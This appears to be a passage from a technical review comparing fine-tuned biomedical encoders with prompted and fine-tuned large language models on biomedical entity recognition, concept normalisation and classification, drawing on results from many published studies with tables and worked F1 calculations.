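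BERT's vocabulary reflects general English, so it splits "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, into "na", "lo", "xon" and "e". PubMedBERT, whose vocabulary comes from PubMed abstracts, keeps the word whole. Gu, Tinn and colleagues, who introduced PubMedBERT, argued that a model does better with a biomedical vocabulary and pretraining from scratch on biomedical text.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Neural Language Models for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2021), Tinn, Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger encoders of about 340 million parameters. On a benchmark of 13 datasets, PubMedBERT averaged 82.9 and BioBERT 80.1. The researchers credit PubMedBERT's vocabulary and pretraining together, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Most of the lead comes from two question-answering datasets, where PubMedBERT was ahead by 12 and 14 points. On the five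 named entity recognition datasets, the two models were within a point of each other, and BioBERT was slightly better on NCBI-Disease. BlueBERT trailed PubMedBERT by 2 to 4 points on the same five.

Another of their experiments suggests that finding names does not require a large model. They removed the top six of the twelve layers in the standard PubMedBERT before fine-tuning it. Its score on NCBI-Disease fell only from 87.8 to 87.4, while its score on BioASQ, a question-answering dataset, fell from 87.6 to 74.0.

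Newer results give little support to the idea that the vocabulary itself matters. Song and colleagues tested several encoders as the retriever in their system. Accuracy was 82.1% with PubMedBERT and 82.4% with BioBERT, whose standard version keeps BERT's general vocabulary. It reached 87.1% with BioLORD, which was trained on the names and definitions of medical concepts. PubMedBERT beat plain BERT in *CondRelBench*, but the two models differ in pretraining text as well as vocabulary.

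GPT-5 did much better on chemicals than on diseases. If broken-up words were a main cause of the large models' low scores, chemical names should give them the most trouble, since these tend to be long and unlike ordinary English. GPT-5.4 and Gemma also often missed "died" and "death" in the prion abstracts, though neither word is rare or hard to tokenise.

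## Experiments that vary the tuning

Rare vocabulary explains why large models fail to recall codes, but not why they do badly at named entity recognition. Training experiments give better evidence of the cause, because researchers can change how a model learns while keeping its size, architecture and pretraining text the same.

### One model, prompted and tuned

Ye and Mitchell (2026) ran such an experiment in *Where do LLMs currently stand on biomedical NER*, using Mistral Small 3.1, a general open-weight model from March 2025 with 24 billion parameters. In the prompted condition, each prompt included the ten training texts most similar to the test text, with their labels. In the tuned condition, they trained the model on the whole training set with LoRA. They also fine-tuned four encoders on the same labels, including BioLinkBERT, a biomedical model whose pretraining used the links between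 papers.

On NCBI-Disease, prompted Mistral scored 0.724, tuned Mistral 0.869 and BioLinkBERT 0.891. Tuning therefore closed 0.145 of a gap of 0.167:

$$\frac{F_{\text{tuned}}-F_{\text{prompted}}}{F_{\text{encoder}}-F_{\text{prompted}}} = \frac{0.869-0.724}{0.891-0.724} \approx 87\%$$

The table repeats the calculation for the other datasets. The MedMentions test uses 21 broad entity types. MT-Samples contains 163 synthetic discharge summaries, and VAERS contains 91 safety reports about effects on the nervous system.

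| Dataset | Mistral, ten examples | Mistral, tuned | Best encoder | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 0.724 | 0.869 | 0.891 | 87% |
| BC5CDR | 0.770 | 0.868 | 0.940 | 58% |
| MedMentions | 0.509 | 0.583 | 0.639 | 57% |
| MT-Samples | 0.680 | 0.812 | 0.800 | 110% |
| VAERS | 0.546 | 0.688 | 0.697 | 94% |

Tuning closed more than half the gap on every dataset, and on the discharge summaries the tuned Mistral outperformed the encoders. Most of the prompted model's shortfall therefore comes from a lack of training on the labels. Tuning closed less of the gap on BC5CDR and MedMentions, perhaps partly because Mistral was trained for fewer passes on them. It made 30 passes over the NCBI-Disease training set but only 15 over BC5CDR and 5 over MedMentions, while the encoders made 30 over each. The number of passes was probably limited by training time, since the five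 passes over MedMentions took 22 hours on a fast graphics processor, while BioLinkBERT needed 50 minutes on a slower one.

Output format does not explain Mistral's improvement. With ten examples, the prompted model always followed the required format on four of the datasets and broke it for only 2.8% of the MedMentions abstracts, which the researchers left out of its score. Smaller models broke the format much more often. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave unusable answers for 29% of the NCBI-Disease abstracts, and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did so for 48% of the MedMentions abstracts. Even their usable answers scored only 0.55 and 0.33.

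Ye and Mitchell also compared two sizes of Gemma 3 on NCBI-Disease. Going from 12 to 27 billion parameters cut the share of answers with an unusable format from 9% to zero, but F1 for finding diseases rose only from 0.653 to 0.654.

Tuning improved Mistral's precision more than its recall on all five datasets. On NCBI-Disease, precision rose from 0.684 to 0.880 and recall from 0.770 to 0.860. The prompted model had found most of the mentions, but it also marked many phrases that the annotators had not. Fewer boundary errors cannot explain the larger rise in precision, because each boundary error lowers precision and recall about equally. The tuned model probably learned the annotation conventions better, since many of the rules for NCBI-Disease concern what to skip. A lack of medical vocabulary is a less likely explanation for the prompted model's errors, because it should mainly cause missed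 mentions.

Tuning does not always have this effect. Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, tuned open models on 200 dental notes that dentists had labelled with 19 entity types. Ordinary fine-tuning raised recall but made the models label too much text. A second stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, improved precision and kept most of the gain in recall. After both stages, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.864 on 1,000 held-out notes, with lenient matching of entity boundaries.

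Han and colleagues' results on Japanese case reports show that a model's prompted score can be a poor guide to its score after tuning. The eight models with at least 13 billion parameters scored between 0.025 and 0.337 zero-shot, but after tuning their scores were within about 0.03 of one another. SIP-jmed, which had the lowest zero-shot score, gained 0.87 and came within 0.01 of MedGemma, which had started with the highest. SIP-jmed's low initial score was partly a matter of format, since 92 of its 433 zero-shot answers were unreadable. Llama 3.3 had no unreadable answers, yet its score still rose from 0.273 to 0.914, the highest of all.

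The zero-shot prompt listed 109 label names, such as "judge-Suspicious-patient" and "quality_progress-recover-others", but did not define them. Someone with medical training would probably also struggle to apply these labels from their names alone.

When Han and colleagues required the extracted text to match exactly, the eight tuned models scored between 0.840 and 0.880, and the two BERT models scored 0.764 and 0.803. The researchers also repeatedly resampled the 36 test documents to estimate the uncertainty of the lenient scores, and each of the eight models had a lead over the clinical BERT model that was clearly above zero. In Ye and Mitchell's tests, however, tuned Mistral trailed the best encoder on four of five datasets, so which kind of model performs better after tuning depends on the dataset and the models.

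Fine-tuning can also make a model dependent on the form of its prompt. Ye and Mitchell tuned Mistral on MedMentions using prompts without solved examples. The model scored 0.553 on test prompts of the same kind, but 0.112 when the prompts included one solved example. Its medical knowledge was the same in both tests, so a low score after tuning may only mean that the test prompts differ from the training prompts.

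### How many labels an encoder needs

Fine-tuned encoders lose their advantage over prompted models when labels are scarce. Ye and Mitchell cut the MedMentions training set to 20, 40 and 100 abstracts, fine-tuned three encoders on each subset, and compared them with Mistral prompted with ten examples.

| Labelled abstracts | BioLinkBERT | PubMedBERT | BioBERT | Mistral, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
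| 20 | 0.356 | 0.370 | 0.332 | 0.433 |
| 40 | 0.403 | 0.411 | 0.365 | 0.449 |
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.502 | 0.464 | 0.454 |
| 2,635 | 0.632 | 0.639 | 0.613 | 0.509 |

The first three rows come from 40 test abstracts and the last from the full test portion, so the last row is only roughly comparable. Prompting does better than the encoders with 20 and 40 labelled abstracts, but all three encoders are ahead with 100. The paper puts the crossover at about 60 abstracts, but it shows no result between 40 and 100. If scores changed linearly between those two points, PubMedBERT would overtake Mistral at about 65.

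The curves differ in shape because an encoder learns from every label it is given, while the prompt always holds ten examples. A larger labelled collection only lets the program find examples more similar to the input.

Annotating even 20 abstracts takes a lot of work. The test portion of this dataset has about 45 marked mentions per abstract, so 20 abstracts contain roughly 900 labels and 100 contain about 4,500. These labels cover 21 entity types. An encoder might need fewer abstracts for a task with only one or two, but Ye and Mitchell tested only this dataset.

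They also varied the quality of the labels by replacing the human labels in the MedMentions training portion with labels generated by language models, then removing some of the errors to produce sets with different amounts of noise. BioLinkBERT scored 0.632 when trained on the human labels. When half the labels were noise, it scored between 0.455 and 0.521, depending on which model had generated the labels.

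Prompted Mistral was much less sensitive to label noise. As the noise in its examples rose from 10% to 50%, its score fell from 0.491 to 0.433 with labels from Microsoft's Phi-4, and changed by no more than a point with labels from the other three models. If the model were learning detailed annotation rules from its ten examples, faulty labels should have hurt it more. The examples seem to convey mainly the task's format and general nature.

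Mistral did learn one general tendency from the examples, which was to mark fewer mentions. Gemma 3 had missed many mentions when it labelled the training abstracts, and when the examples had 60% noise from Gemma 3, Mistral's precision was higher and its recall lower than with 10% noise.

### Few labels at a cancer registry

Gondara, Sayle and colleagues (2025), in *Small or Large?*, found a similar limit on a classification task. They used pathology reports from the British Columbia Cancer Registry for three tasks with different amounts of training data:

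- deciding whether the registry must record a tumour, with 40,000 training reports
- assigning a tumour to one of 19 groups, with 16,000 training reports
- choosing among the six most common leukaemia types, with 1,000 training reports

The encoders were the general model RoBERTa (125 million parameters), PathologyBERT (108 million), and the clinical model GatorTron (345 million). The large model, Mistral NeMo (12 billion), received instructions but no examples. The table gives macro-F1 and includes two encoders that the researchers pretrained further on the registry's reports.

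| Model | Must be recorded | Tumour group | Leukaemia type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo, zero-shot | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| PathologyBERT, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GatorTron, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa, registry text, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| GatorTron, registry text, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The fine-tuned encoders outperformed the large model, Mistral NeMo, on the first two tasks. The paper's summary describes this advantage as consistent, but on the third task RoBERTa and PathologyBERT scored 4 and 5 points below Mistral NeMo. GatorTron beat it by 13 points with the same 1,000 reports, so the number of labels needed also depends on the encoder.

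The first task shows that having many labels can matter even when the question sounds simple. Governing bodies set the rules on which tumours a registry must record, so a model can recognise a tumour correctly and still wrongly decide whether the rules cover it. Training on 40,000 decisions made under those rules is a good way to teach them.

Gondara and colleagues did not fine-tune Mistral NeMo, because they wanted to reflect the limited computing resources of many institutions. Their results therefore cannot separate the effect of model size from that of tuning.

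The paper also reports "zero-shot" scores for the encoders, which are 0.34 to 0.40 on the first task and 0.01 on the second. These say almost nothing about what the encoders know. Before fine-tuning, the weights in an encoder's output layer are normally random, so the model can only guess, and it may give nearly every report the same label. If a label applies to a share $p$ of the reports and the model assigns it to all of them, precision is $p$ and recall is 1. That label's F1 is then $2p/(1+p)$, while every other label scores zero. With $K$ labels,

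$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For two equally common labels this gives 0.33, and for 19 labels with $p = 0.1$ it gives 0.01. The reported scores are close to these values, so RoBERTa's rise from 0.34 to 0.96 on the first task shows that the output layer must be trained, but it doesn't show how much the encoder learned about cancer.

### More medical text

The last two rows of the registry table show the effect of further pretraining on unlabelled text. Gondara and colleagues continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GatorTron on one million of the registry's reports. On the leukaemia task, this raised RoBERTa's score from 0.61 to 0.71 and GatorTron's from 0.78 to 0.89. On the two tasks with more labels, GatorTron gained nothing, while RoBERTa gained one point on one and six on the other.

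This is good evidence that familiarity with a field's language helps when labels are few. It is weaker evidence that medical knowledge helps, because the models also learned local abbreviations and phrasing from the registry's reports. The leukaemia test has only 447 reports across six types, and the paper doesn't give margins of error or state whether the million reports included those in the test.

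Ye and Mitchell's results for encoders fit the same pattern. ModernBERT, a general encoder from 2024, scored below all three biomedical encoders on every dataset after the same fine-tuning. It was 3 to 6 points behind the best of them on four datasets and 17 points behind on VAERS, which comes from only 91 reports. ModernBERT has a different architecture, so biomedical pretraining may not be the only cause of the gap.

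Large models benefit less reliably from extra medical training. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024) compared medical models with general ones from the same family. The tests used recently published material that the medical models were unlikely to have trained on, including multiple-choice questions about patient cases from *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The table shows accuracy in percent.

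| General model | Medical version | JAMA, general | JAMA, medical | NEJM, general | NEJM, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Med42 | 45.7 | 52.9 | 43.5 | 56.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | ClinicalCamel | 45.7 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenBioLLM-8B | 57.1 | 17.9 | 64.3 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | OpenBioLLM-70B | 65.0 | 66.4 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| Mistral 7B | BioMistral | 52.1 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 37.2 |
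| Mistral 7B | JSL-MedMNX | 52.1 | 53.6 | 46.4 | 46.7 |

Med42 improved on both tests, two of the medical models got much worse on both, and the other three changed little or had mixed results. The medical models did worse on tasks that depended less on medical knowledge. For example, OpenBioLLM-70B's summaries of patients' current problems, written from clinical notes, shared much less wording with the reference summaries than Llama 3's did.

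Some of the losses probably reflect damage to the models' ability to follow instructions rather than a loss of medical knowledge. PMC-LLaMA, the biomedical model that also did poorly in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, got 2.3% of the NEJM questions right, far below what random guessing on a multiple-choice test would achieve. It and two other medical models had at first produced incomprehensible answers, and the researchers had to rearrange the prompts for them. Extra training on medical text can evidently cause this kind of damage.

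These models date from 2023 and 2024, and most of the tests are not extraction tasks. Han and colleagues compared newer pairs of medical and general models on named entity recognition, before and after fine-tuning on the same labels. Each number below is the medical model's lenient F1 minus the general model's.

| Pair | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SIP-jmed-13B and LLM-jp-3.1-13B | −0.013 | +0.007 |
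| MedGemma-27B and Gemma-3-27B | +0.018 | +0.001 |
| Med42-70B and Llama-3.3-70B | −0.137 | −0.004 |

The largest difference before tuning favoured the general model. After tuning, the medical and general models in each pair differed by less than one point, and the MedGemma difference changed sign when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. The pairs are not perfectly matched, since this version of Med42 builds on Llama 3 and its partner is the later Llama 3.3. But fine-tuning on the task's labels added at least 57 points to every model, so any benefit from medical pretraining was much smaller.

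Dorfner and colleagues suggest that general models have already seen much of the medical text available on the web, so they gain little from further training on it. This could also explain why the registry's reports helped the encoders, since hospital records are not public. None of these studies tested whether a large general model would also benefit from training on a million unpublished pathology reports.

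### Whether tuning adds facts

If fine-tuning worked mainly by adding medical facts, it should be good at teaching a model facts. Identifiers are a convenient test because each name's identifier is a single fact with one right answer. Pericharla and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 200 pairs of names and identifiers from each of three vocabularies. They trained a separate model for each vocabulary and each direction, from name to identifier or the reverse. They phrased each pair in five ways and made 20 passes over the data, then tested the models on the trained pairs and on thousands of others.

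The table shows the percentage of answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

| Given, and asked for | Trained pairs: newly right | Unseen pairs: newly right | Unseen pairs: newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign or symptom, phenotype code | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Part of a cell, Gene Ontology code | 77.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Protein, gene symbol | 24.0 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Gene symbol, protein | 48.0 | 13.9 | 6.0 |

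The phenotype model learned almost nothing, even about the 200 codes in its training set. The Gene Ontology model memorised most of its training codes, but its accuracy fell slightly on codes outside the training set. Only the gene models improved on pairs outside their training sets.

Pericharla and colleagues count newly correct answers on unseen pairs as generalisation, but do not subtract the newly incorrect ones. Subtracting those leaves smaller net gains of 2.4 points for finding the symbol and 7.9 for finding the protein.

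The failure to generalise to unseen codes was almost inevitable. The digits of one phenotype code cannot be predicted from those of another, so 200 examples contain no information about the remaining 18,600 codes. A fine-tuned model could produce an unseen code only if it had already learned the code in pretraining and tuning made it easier to retrieve.

Gene symbols differ because many resemble the names they stand for. The researchers think this lexicalisation makes the model's existing knowledge easier to reach. Another possible cause is that the tuned model learned the naming style preferred by UniProt, the database that supplied the protein names. The test accepted only one name per protein, so learning this additional convention would raise the score without adding any knowledge of proteins.

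The tuned model also scored lower than GPT-4o, a larger model used without tuning. Across trained and unseen pairs together, the tuned model reached 0.6% on phenotype codes (GPT-4o reached 8.8%), 9.8% on Gene Ontology codes (35.6%) and 77.0% on gene symbols (95.3%). Named entity recognition showed the opposite result, with a tuned 24-billion-parameter Mistral outscoring prompted GPT-4o on all five of Ye and Mitchell's datasets. A model can learn rules from a few hundred labelled abstracts and apply them to new abstracts, but training on 200 codes doesn't teach it any others.

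### A study that reported success

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on codes from the same phenotype ontology and reported 98.4% accuracy on the names in the training set. Before tuning, the model had answered with arbitrary strings of digits.

The most important difference is that their training data covered all 17,066 concepts in the ontology, so the model had seen every code in the test. The 98.4% measures memorisation, so the comparable figure is the 3.0% that Pericharla and colleagues' model scored on its own training names.

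The amount of training helps explain the remaining gap. *Prior Knowledge Shapes Fine-Tuning Success for Biomedical Term Normalization* (2025) describes a third case, in which researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the whole ontology for only three passes. They tested it on 799 terms from neurologists' notes, all of them also in the training data.

| Study | Codes in training | Exposures per code | Accuracy on trained names |
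|---|---|---|---|
| Pericharla and colleagues | 200 | 100 | 3.0% |
| *Prior Knowledge Shapes Fine-Tuning Success for Biomedical Term Normalization* | 18,988 | 15 | 14.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 17,066 | 100 | 98.4% |

The number of exposures, which is the number of passes times the number of phrasings, does not explain the results on its own, because the first and last studies both showed the model each code 100 times. But their batch sizes imply very different amounts of training, with about 600 updates to the model's weights for Pericharla and colleagues and about 13,000 for Wang and colleagues. Pericharla and colleagues also used a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, twenty times lower than Han and colleagues did, so their phenotype model may simply have needed more training. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was much lower after 20 passes than after 60 or 70, when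 it stopped rising.

Prior exposure also matters. The settings that failed for phenotype codes worked for Gene Ontology codes, which appear more often in published papers. In the neurology study, the researchers sampled 50 answers for each term before tuning. Tuning brought the clearest improvement on terms whose correct code had appeared at least once but in fewer than 20% of the samples. The model improved much less on terms whose correct code had never appeared.

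These results suggest that fine-tuning can add facts to a model, but that it takes many repetitions when the model starts with no trace of them. The experiments used different versions of Llama and changed several settings at once, so they cannot show how much each factor contributed.

### New names for trained concepts

Wang and colleagues also tested names absent from the training data. They trained one model on only the official names and another on those names plus half of each concept's listed synonyms. For comparison, they built a keyword index of all the names and synonyms, which returns the concept whose words best match the query. The table gives accuracy in percent.

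| Query | Tuned on names | Tuned on names and synonyms | Keyword index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official names from training | 98.4 | 99.7 | – |
| Held-out synonyms | 11.2 | 92.7 | – |
| Names with one mistyped letter | 10.2 | 36.1 | 45.0 |
| Matching terms from SNOMED CT | 3.7 | 24.8 | 39.6 |
| Lay terms written by ChatGPT | 4.6 | 23.1 | 26.5 |

The model trained on official names could produce nearly every code, but it found only 11.2% of them when the query used a synonym. It had mostly learned to link each code to the exact wording of its official name. A single wrong letter made it fail in about 90% of cases.

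Adding half of the synonyms to the training data raised accuracy on the other half to 92.7%. This is progress with new wording but not with new concepts, since the model had already seen every code. The held-out synonyms were also often close to the ones in training. The names for hearing impairment, for instance, include both "hypacusis" and "hypoacusis". Accuracy dropped to 24.8% on terms from SNOMED CT, a vocabulary with a different style. Many of those terms contain hyphens, as in "Kidney - Abnormal", and removing them recovered about five percentage points.

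The wording of the question mattered too. The researchers trained the models on one sentence pattern, "The Human Phenotype Ontology term [name] is identified by the HPO ID [code]", and used the same pattern in these tests. When they shortened the test prompt to "HPO ID of [name] is", the models performed poorly, even on names from the training set.

The keyword index outperformed both tuned models on all four kinds of query for which the paper compares them. On names with up to three wrong letters, the index scored 18.9% and the better model 8.2%. The index could use every listed synonym, while the better model was trained on only half of them. After 30 more training passes on deliberately mistyped names, that model outperformed the index on both kinds of misspelling, scoring 61.8% on names with one wrong letter and 25.3% on names with up to three. Unlike SapBERT, which looks codes up, Llama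 2 had to learn the names and digits together, and its wrong answers were typically off by one or two digits at the end of the code.

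## Error analyses and prompt experiments

The tuning experiments don't show what a large model learns from the labels. The model may already interpret the text correctly but lose points because its answers take the wrong form or follow the wrong rules. If so, many of its errors should look reasonable to someone who hasn't read the annotation guidelines, and a better prompt should remove them without training.

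### Answers that a program cannot read

Chen and colleagues read the raw answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on three datasets and counted the malformed ones. They called an answer inconsistent if it addressed the question in the wrong format, and hallucinated if it did not address the question. For instance, when the task was to choose topics for an article, Llama 2 sometimes output a request for the list of relevant topics.

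On HoC, the dataset of cancer topics, 171 of Llama 2's 315 zero-shot answers were malformed (69 inconsistent and 102 hallucinated). Adding one solved example to the prompt left 23 inconsistent answers and no hallucinated ones. Llama 2 also gave malformed answers to 17% of the ChemProt items and inconsistent answers to 32% of the MedQA questions, and one example greatly reduced both. The researchers found no malformed or inconsistent answers after fine-tuning.

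Readable answers were not necessarily right. Adding a single example to the prompt raised Llama 2's score on HoC from 0.13 to 0.31, still less than half of GPT-4's. On ChemProt, Llama 2's score fell from 0.14 to 0.07 even though its answers became easier to read. GPT-4 gave no malformed answers on either dataset, yet it scored less than half as high as the best fine-tuned system on ChemProt. Unreadable output explains some of Llama 2's failures but almost none of GPT-4's.

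### Restricting the answer to valid names

Concept linking requires more exact wording, because a program has to look up the model's answer in a vocabulary. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Large Language Models for Biomedical Entity Linking*, gave models a text with one marked mention and asked what it refers to. For a mention of zirconia, a ceramic, GPT-3.5 answered "Zirconia", which is chemically correct, but the vocabulary lists the substance as zirconium dioxide, so the answer matched no entry. Similarly, Llama 3 answered "wrinkles" where the vocabulary has "wrinkle".

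The researchers scored the same answers in two ways. Their strict rule requires the answer to match one of the concept's names or synonyms exactly. A looser rule, from an earlier study, accepts an answer that contains the correct name or is part of it. The table gives average accuracy in percent on NCBI-Disease, BC5CDR and COMETA. The last column shows the effect of the researchers' own system, LLM4BioEL, which lets a model write only valid names.

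| Model | Looser rule | Strict rule | Strict rule, with LLM4BioEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 44.0 | 12.2 | 89.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 61.7 | 2.0 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 55.9 | 36.3 | 89.9 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 69.7 | 51.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4 | 72.6 | 55.3 | – |

Mistral looks useless under the strict rule but fairly capable under the looser one. The looser rule is too generous, because it accepts "neoplasm of oesophagus" for "benign neoplasm of oesophagus" and a model can often satisfy it by repeating the mention. GPT-4's real accuracy probably lies between its two scores, which on NCBI-Disease are 59.4% and 81.0%. The 33-point gap between GPT-4 and SapBERT is based on the lower score, so part of the gap comes from the exact wording of GPT-4's answers.

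LLM4BioEL works in two steps. A SapBERT model, fine-tuned on the dataset's labels, first retrieves a few candidate names from the vocabulary. Then, as the large model writes its answer, the system blocks every token that does not occur at the same position in one of those names. It also mixes the large model's token probabilities with SapBERT's similarity scores:

$$y_t = \arg\max_y \big[(1-\alpha_t)\,P_{\text{LLM}}(y)\,\delta_t(y) + \alpha_t\,P_{\text{ret}}(y)\big], \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H_{\text{LLM}}}{H_{\text{LLM}}+H_{\text{ret}}}$$

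Here $\delta_t(y)$ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, and $P_{\text{ret}}$ comes from SapBERT's scores. $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. When the large model's prediction is uncertain, its entropy is high and SapBERT's scores get more weight.

With this system every answer was a valid name, and Mistral's accuracy rose from 2% to 90%. Most of the correct answers came from the small SapBERT model and the vocabulary, so the rise doesn't show that Mistral already knew the concepts. The final answer was the same as SapBERT's first choice for 96% to 98% of mentions, and the large model's corrections added between 0.5 and 3.6 points, depending on the dataset. This small contribution also explains why models with 1.5 and 70 billion parameters finish within about a point of each other. When Lin and colleagues replaced the retriever with a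 SapBERT that had not been trained on the dataset's labels, accuracy on COMETA fell from 84.4% to 68.3%.

### Right mention, different boundaries

In named entity recognition, the equivalent problem is a mention with the wrong boundaries. Suppose annotators marked ten mentions in a text. A model finds nine of them, gives three of the nine different boundaries, and marks nothing else. Under exact matching it has six true positives. The three mentions with different boundaries count as three false positives and three false negatives, and the mention it overlooked is a fourth false negative. If any overlap counts as a match, it has nine true positives and one false negative:

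$$F_1^{\text{exact}} = \frac{2\cdot 6}{2\cdot 6+3+4} = \frac{12}{19} \approx 0.63, \qquad F_1^{\text{overlap}} = \frac{2\cdot 9}{2\cdot 9+0+1} = \frac{18}{19} \approx 0.95$$

GPT-4 scored 0.64 on NCBI-Disease with five examples, so in principle it could have overlooked only one disease in ten.

Chen and colleagues' error counts do not show whether it did. For the fine-tuned BioBERT on NCBI-Disease, they report 863 correct mentions, 111 wrong, 97 missing and 269 "boundary issues", against 960 annotated mentions. The correct and missing mentions add up to 960, so "missing" must include every mention that the model found with different boundaries. The correct, wrong and missing counts also give the reported F1 of 0.892, so the 269 boundary issues cannot be additional errors. That number must either count something else or be a mistake.

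No large model got more than 512 of the 960 mentions exactly right. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised Llama 2's correct mentions from 148 to 449, but its F1 scores imply that its false positives also rose, from about 230 to about 950.

*Identifying and Extracting Rare Diseases and Their Phenotypes with Large Language Models* tests entity boundaries more clearly, scoring zero-shot ChatGPT and a fine-tuned clinical BERT model under both exact and relaxed matching.

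| Entity type | ChatGPT, exact | BERT, exact | ChatGPT, relaxed | BERT, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.472 | 0.704 | 0.761 | 0.755 |
| Disease | 0.150 | 0.491 | 0.274 | 0.535 |
| Sign | 0.315 | 0.538 | 0.627 | 0.704 |
| Symptom | 0.126 | 0.648 | 0.155 | 0.724 |
| Overall | 0.262 | 0.591 | 0.472 | 0.689 |

Boundary errors account for the whole gap on rare diseases and most of it on signs, but almost none of it on symptoms. ChatGPT's exact-match precision on symptoms was 0.07 and its recall 0.62, so it marked about nine symptoms for every one the annotators marked. It had trouble identifying which phrases count as symptoms, and lenient scoring doesn't correct for that.

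Fine-tuned models also make boundary errors. In *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), 65.2% of the errors that a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model made on CMeEE-V2, a Chinese medical dataset, involved an answer that overlapped the correct mention but had different boundaries. About half of these were within two tokens of the correct position.

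### Sensible labels that break the rules

Zhao and Goto (2025), in *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?*, repeated Chen and colleagues' approach with the same version of GPT-4 and three randomly chosen examples, then examined the wrong answers. Many were plausible readings of the text that broke a rule in the annotation guidelines. BioRED, which appears in the table, is a dataset of relations among genes, diseases, chemicals and other entities.

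| Text | GPT-4's answer | Annotators' rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Parkinson's disease (PD)" | One mention | Mark the name and the abbreviation separately (BC5CDR) |
| Mexiletine "controlled the ventricular tachycardia" | Positive correlation | A drug that treats a disease has a negative correlation with it (BioRED) |
| "pineal and retinal tumours" | Not marked | Mark classes of disease as well as specific ones (NCBI-Disease) |
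| "apparent deficiency of this enzyme" | "deficiency" is a disease | Never mark "deficiency" on its own (NCBI-Disease) |
| A comparison of sedatives in "patients" | The drug and "patients" are associated | "Patient" is a species, and species have no relations with chemicals (BioRED) |

GPT-4 evidently labelled the relation between mexiletine and a fast heart rhythm positive because the drug helps, while the annotators labelled it negative because the drug reduces the disease. The mistake about Parkinson's disease looks even smaller, but exact matching counts it as three errors, one false positive and two false negatives.

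*SCIRE at BioASQ 2025* (Gupta and Banerjee, 2025) reports the same problem in a competition on papers about gut bacteria and the brain. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, marked "secretory IgA (SIgA)" as one mention where the annotators had marked two. The researchers attribute many of the model's errors to such boundary rules rather than to a lack of understanding. Its micro-F1 was 0.57 with five examples in the prompt and 0.83 after fine-tuning on 319 articles.

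Some of the failures that Zhao and Goto found were real misreadings. In a case report on scleroderma, a disease that hardens the skin, GPT-4 missed that tacrolimus had caused a kidney crisis and attributed the crisis to cyclosporine, which the text links to damage in small blood vessels. When the researchers asked for the same information with a simpler prompt and no strict format, GPT-4 gave the correct pairs. This suggests that having to produce structured output straight away had kept it from working through the text. None of the failures came from unreadable answers once the researchers had finished their output parser.

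Both papers rely on selected examples and don't count how many errors belong to each type. The examples show that models sometimes give sensible answers that break the task's rules, but not that this is the main cause of the performance gap.

Zhao and Goto give more systematic figures, covering whole datasets. In the BC5CDR test set, annotators recorded an average of 2.16 chemical-disease relations per abstract, while a fine-tuned BERT model predicted 2.27 and GPT-4 predicted 2.88. The BERT model had learned how many relations annotators tend to record, but it was worse than GPT-4 at identifying the right ones and had a lower F1. GPT-4's disease mentions were also shorter than the annotators'.

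In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) measured how much such rules lowered GPT-4o's scores on NCBI-Disease. The dataset divides its mentions into four categories that most benchmarks ignore: specific diseases, classes of disease, composite mentions, and disease names that modify another noun. They scored each set of answers with and without these categories, requiring either exact or overlapping boundaries.

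| Prompt | Exact, with category | Exact, any category | Overlap, any category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| With the annotation guidelines | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| With guidelines revised by GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| With guidelines revised by GPT-4o and an expert | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

In the first row, GPT-4o's answers score 0.36 when categories and boundaries count and 0.74 when they don't. More than half of its shortfall therefore comes from phrases it recognised as diseases but gave the wrong category or boundaries.

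The guidelines mainly reduced GPT-4o's false positives. When any overlap with an annotated disease mention counted as a match, regardless of category, precision rose from 0.77 to 0.94. Recall fell from 0.70 to 0.66, so the model still missed about a third of the mentions.

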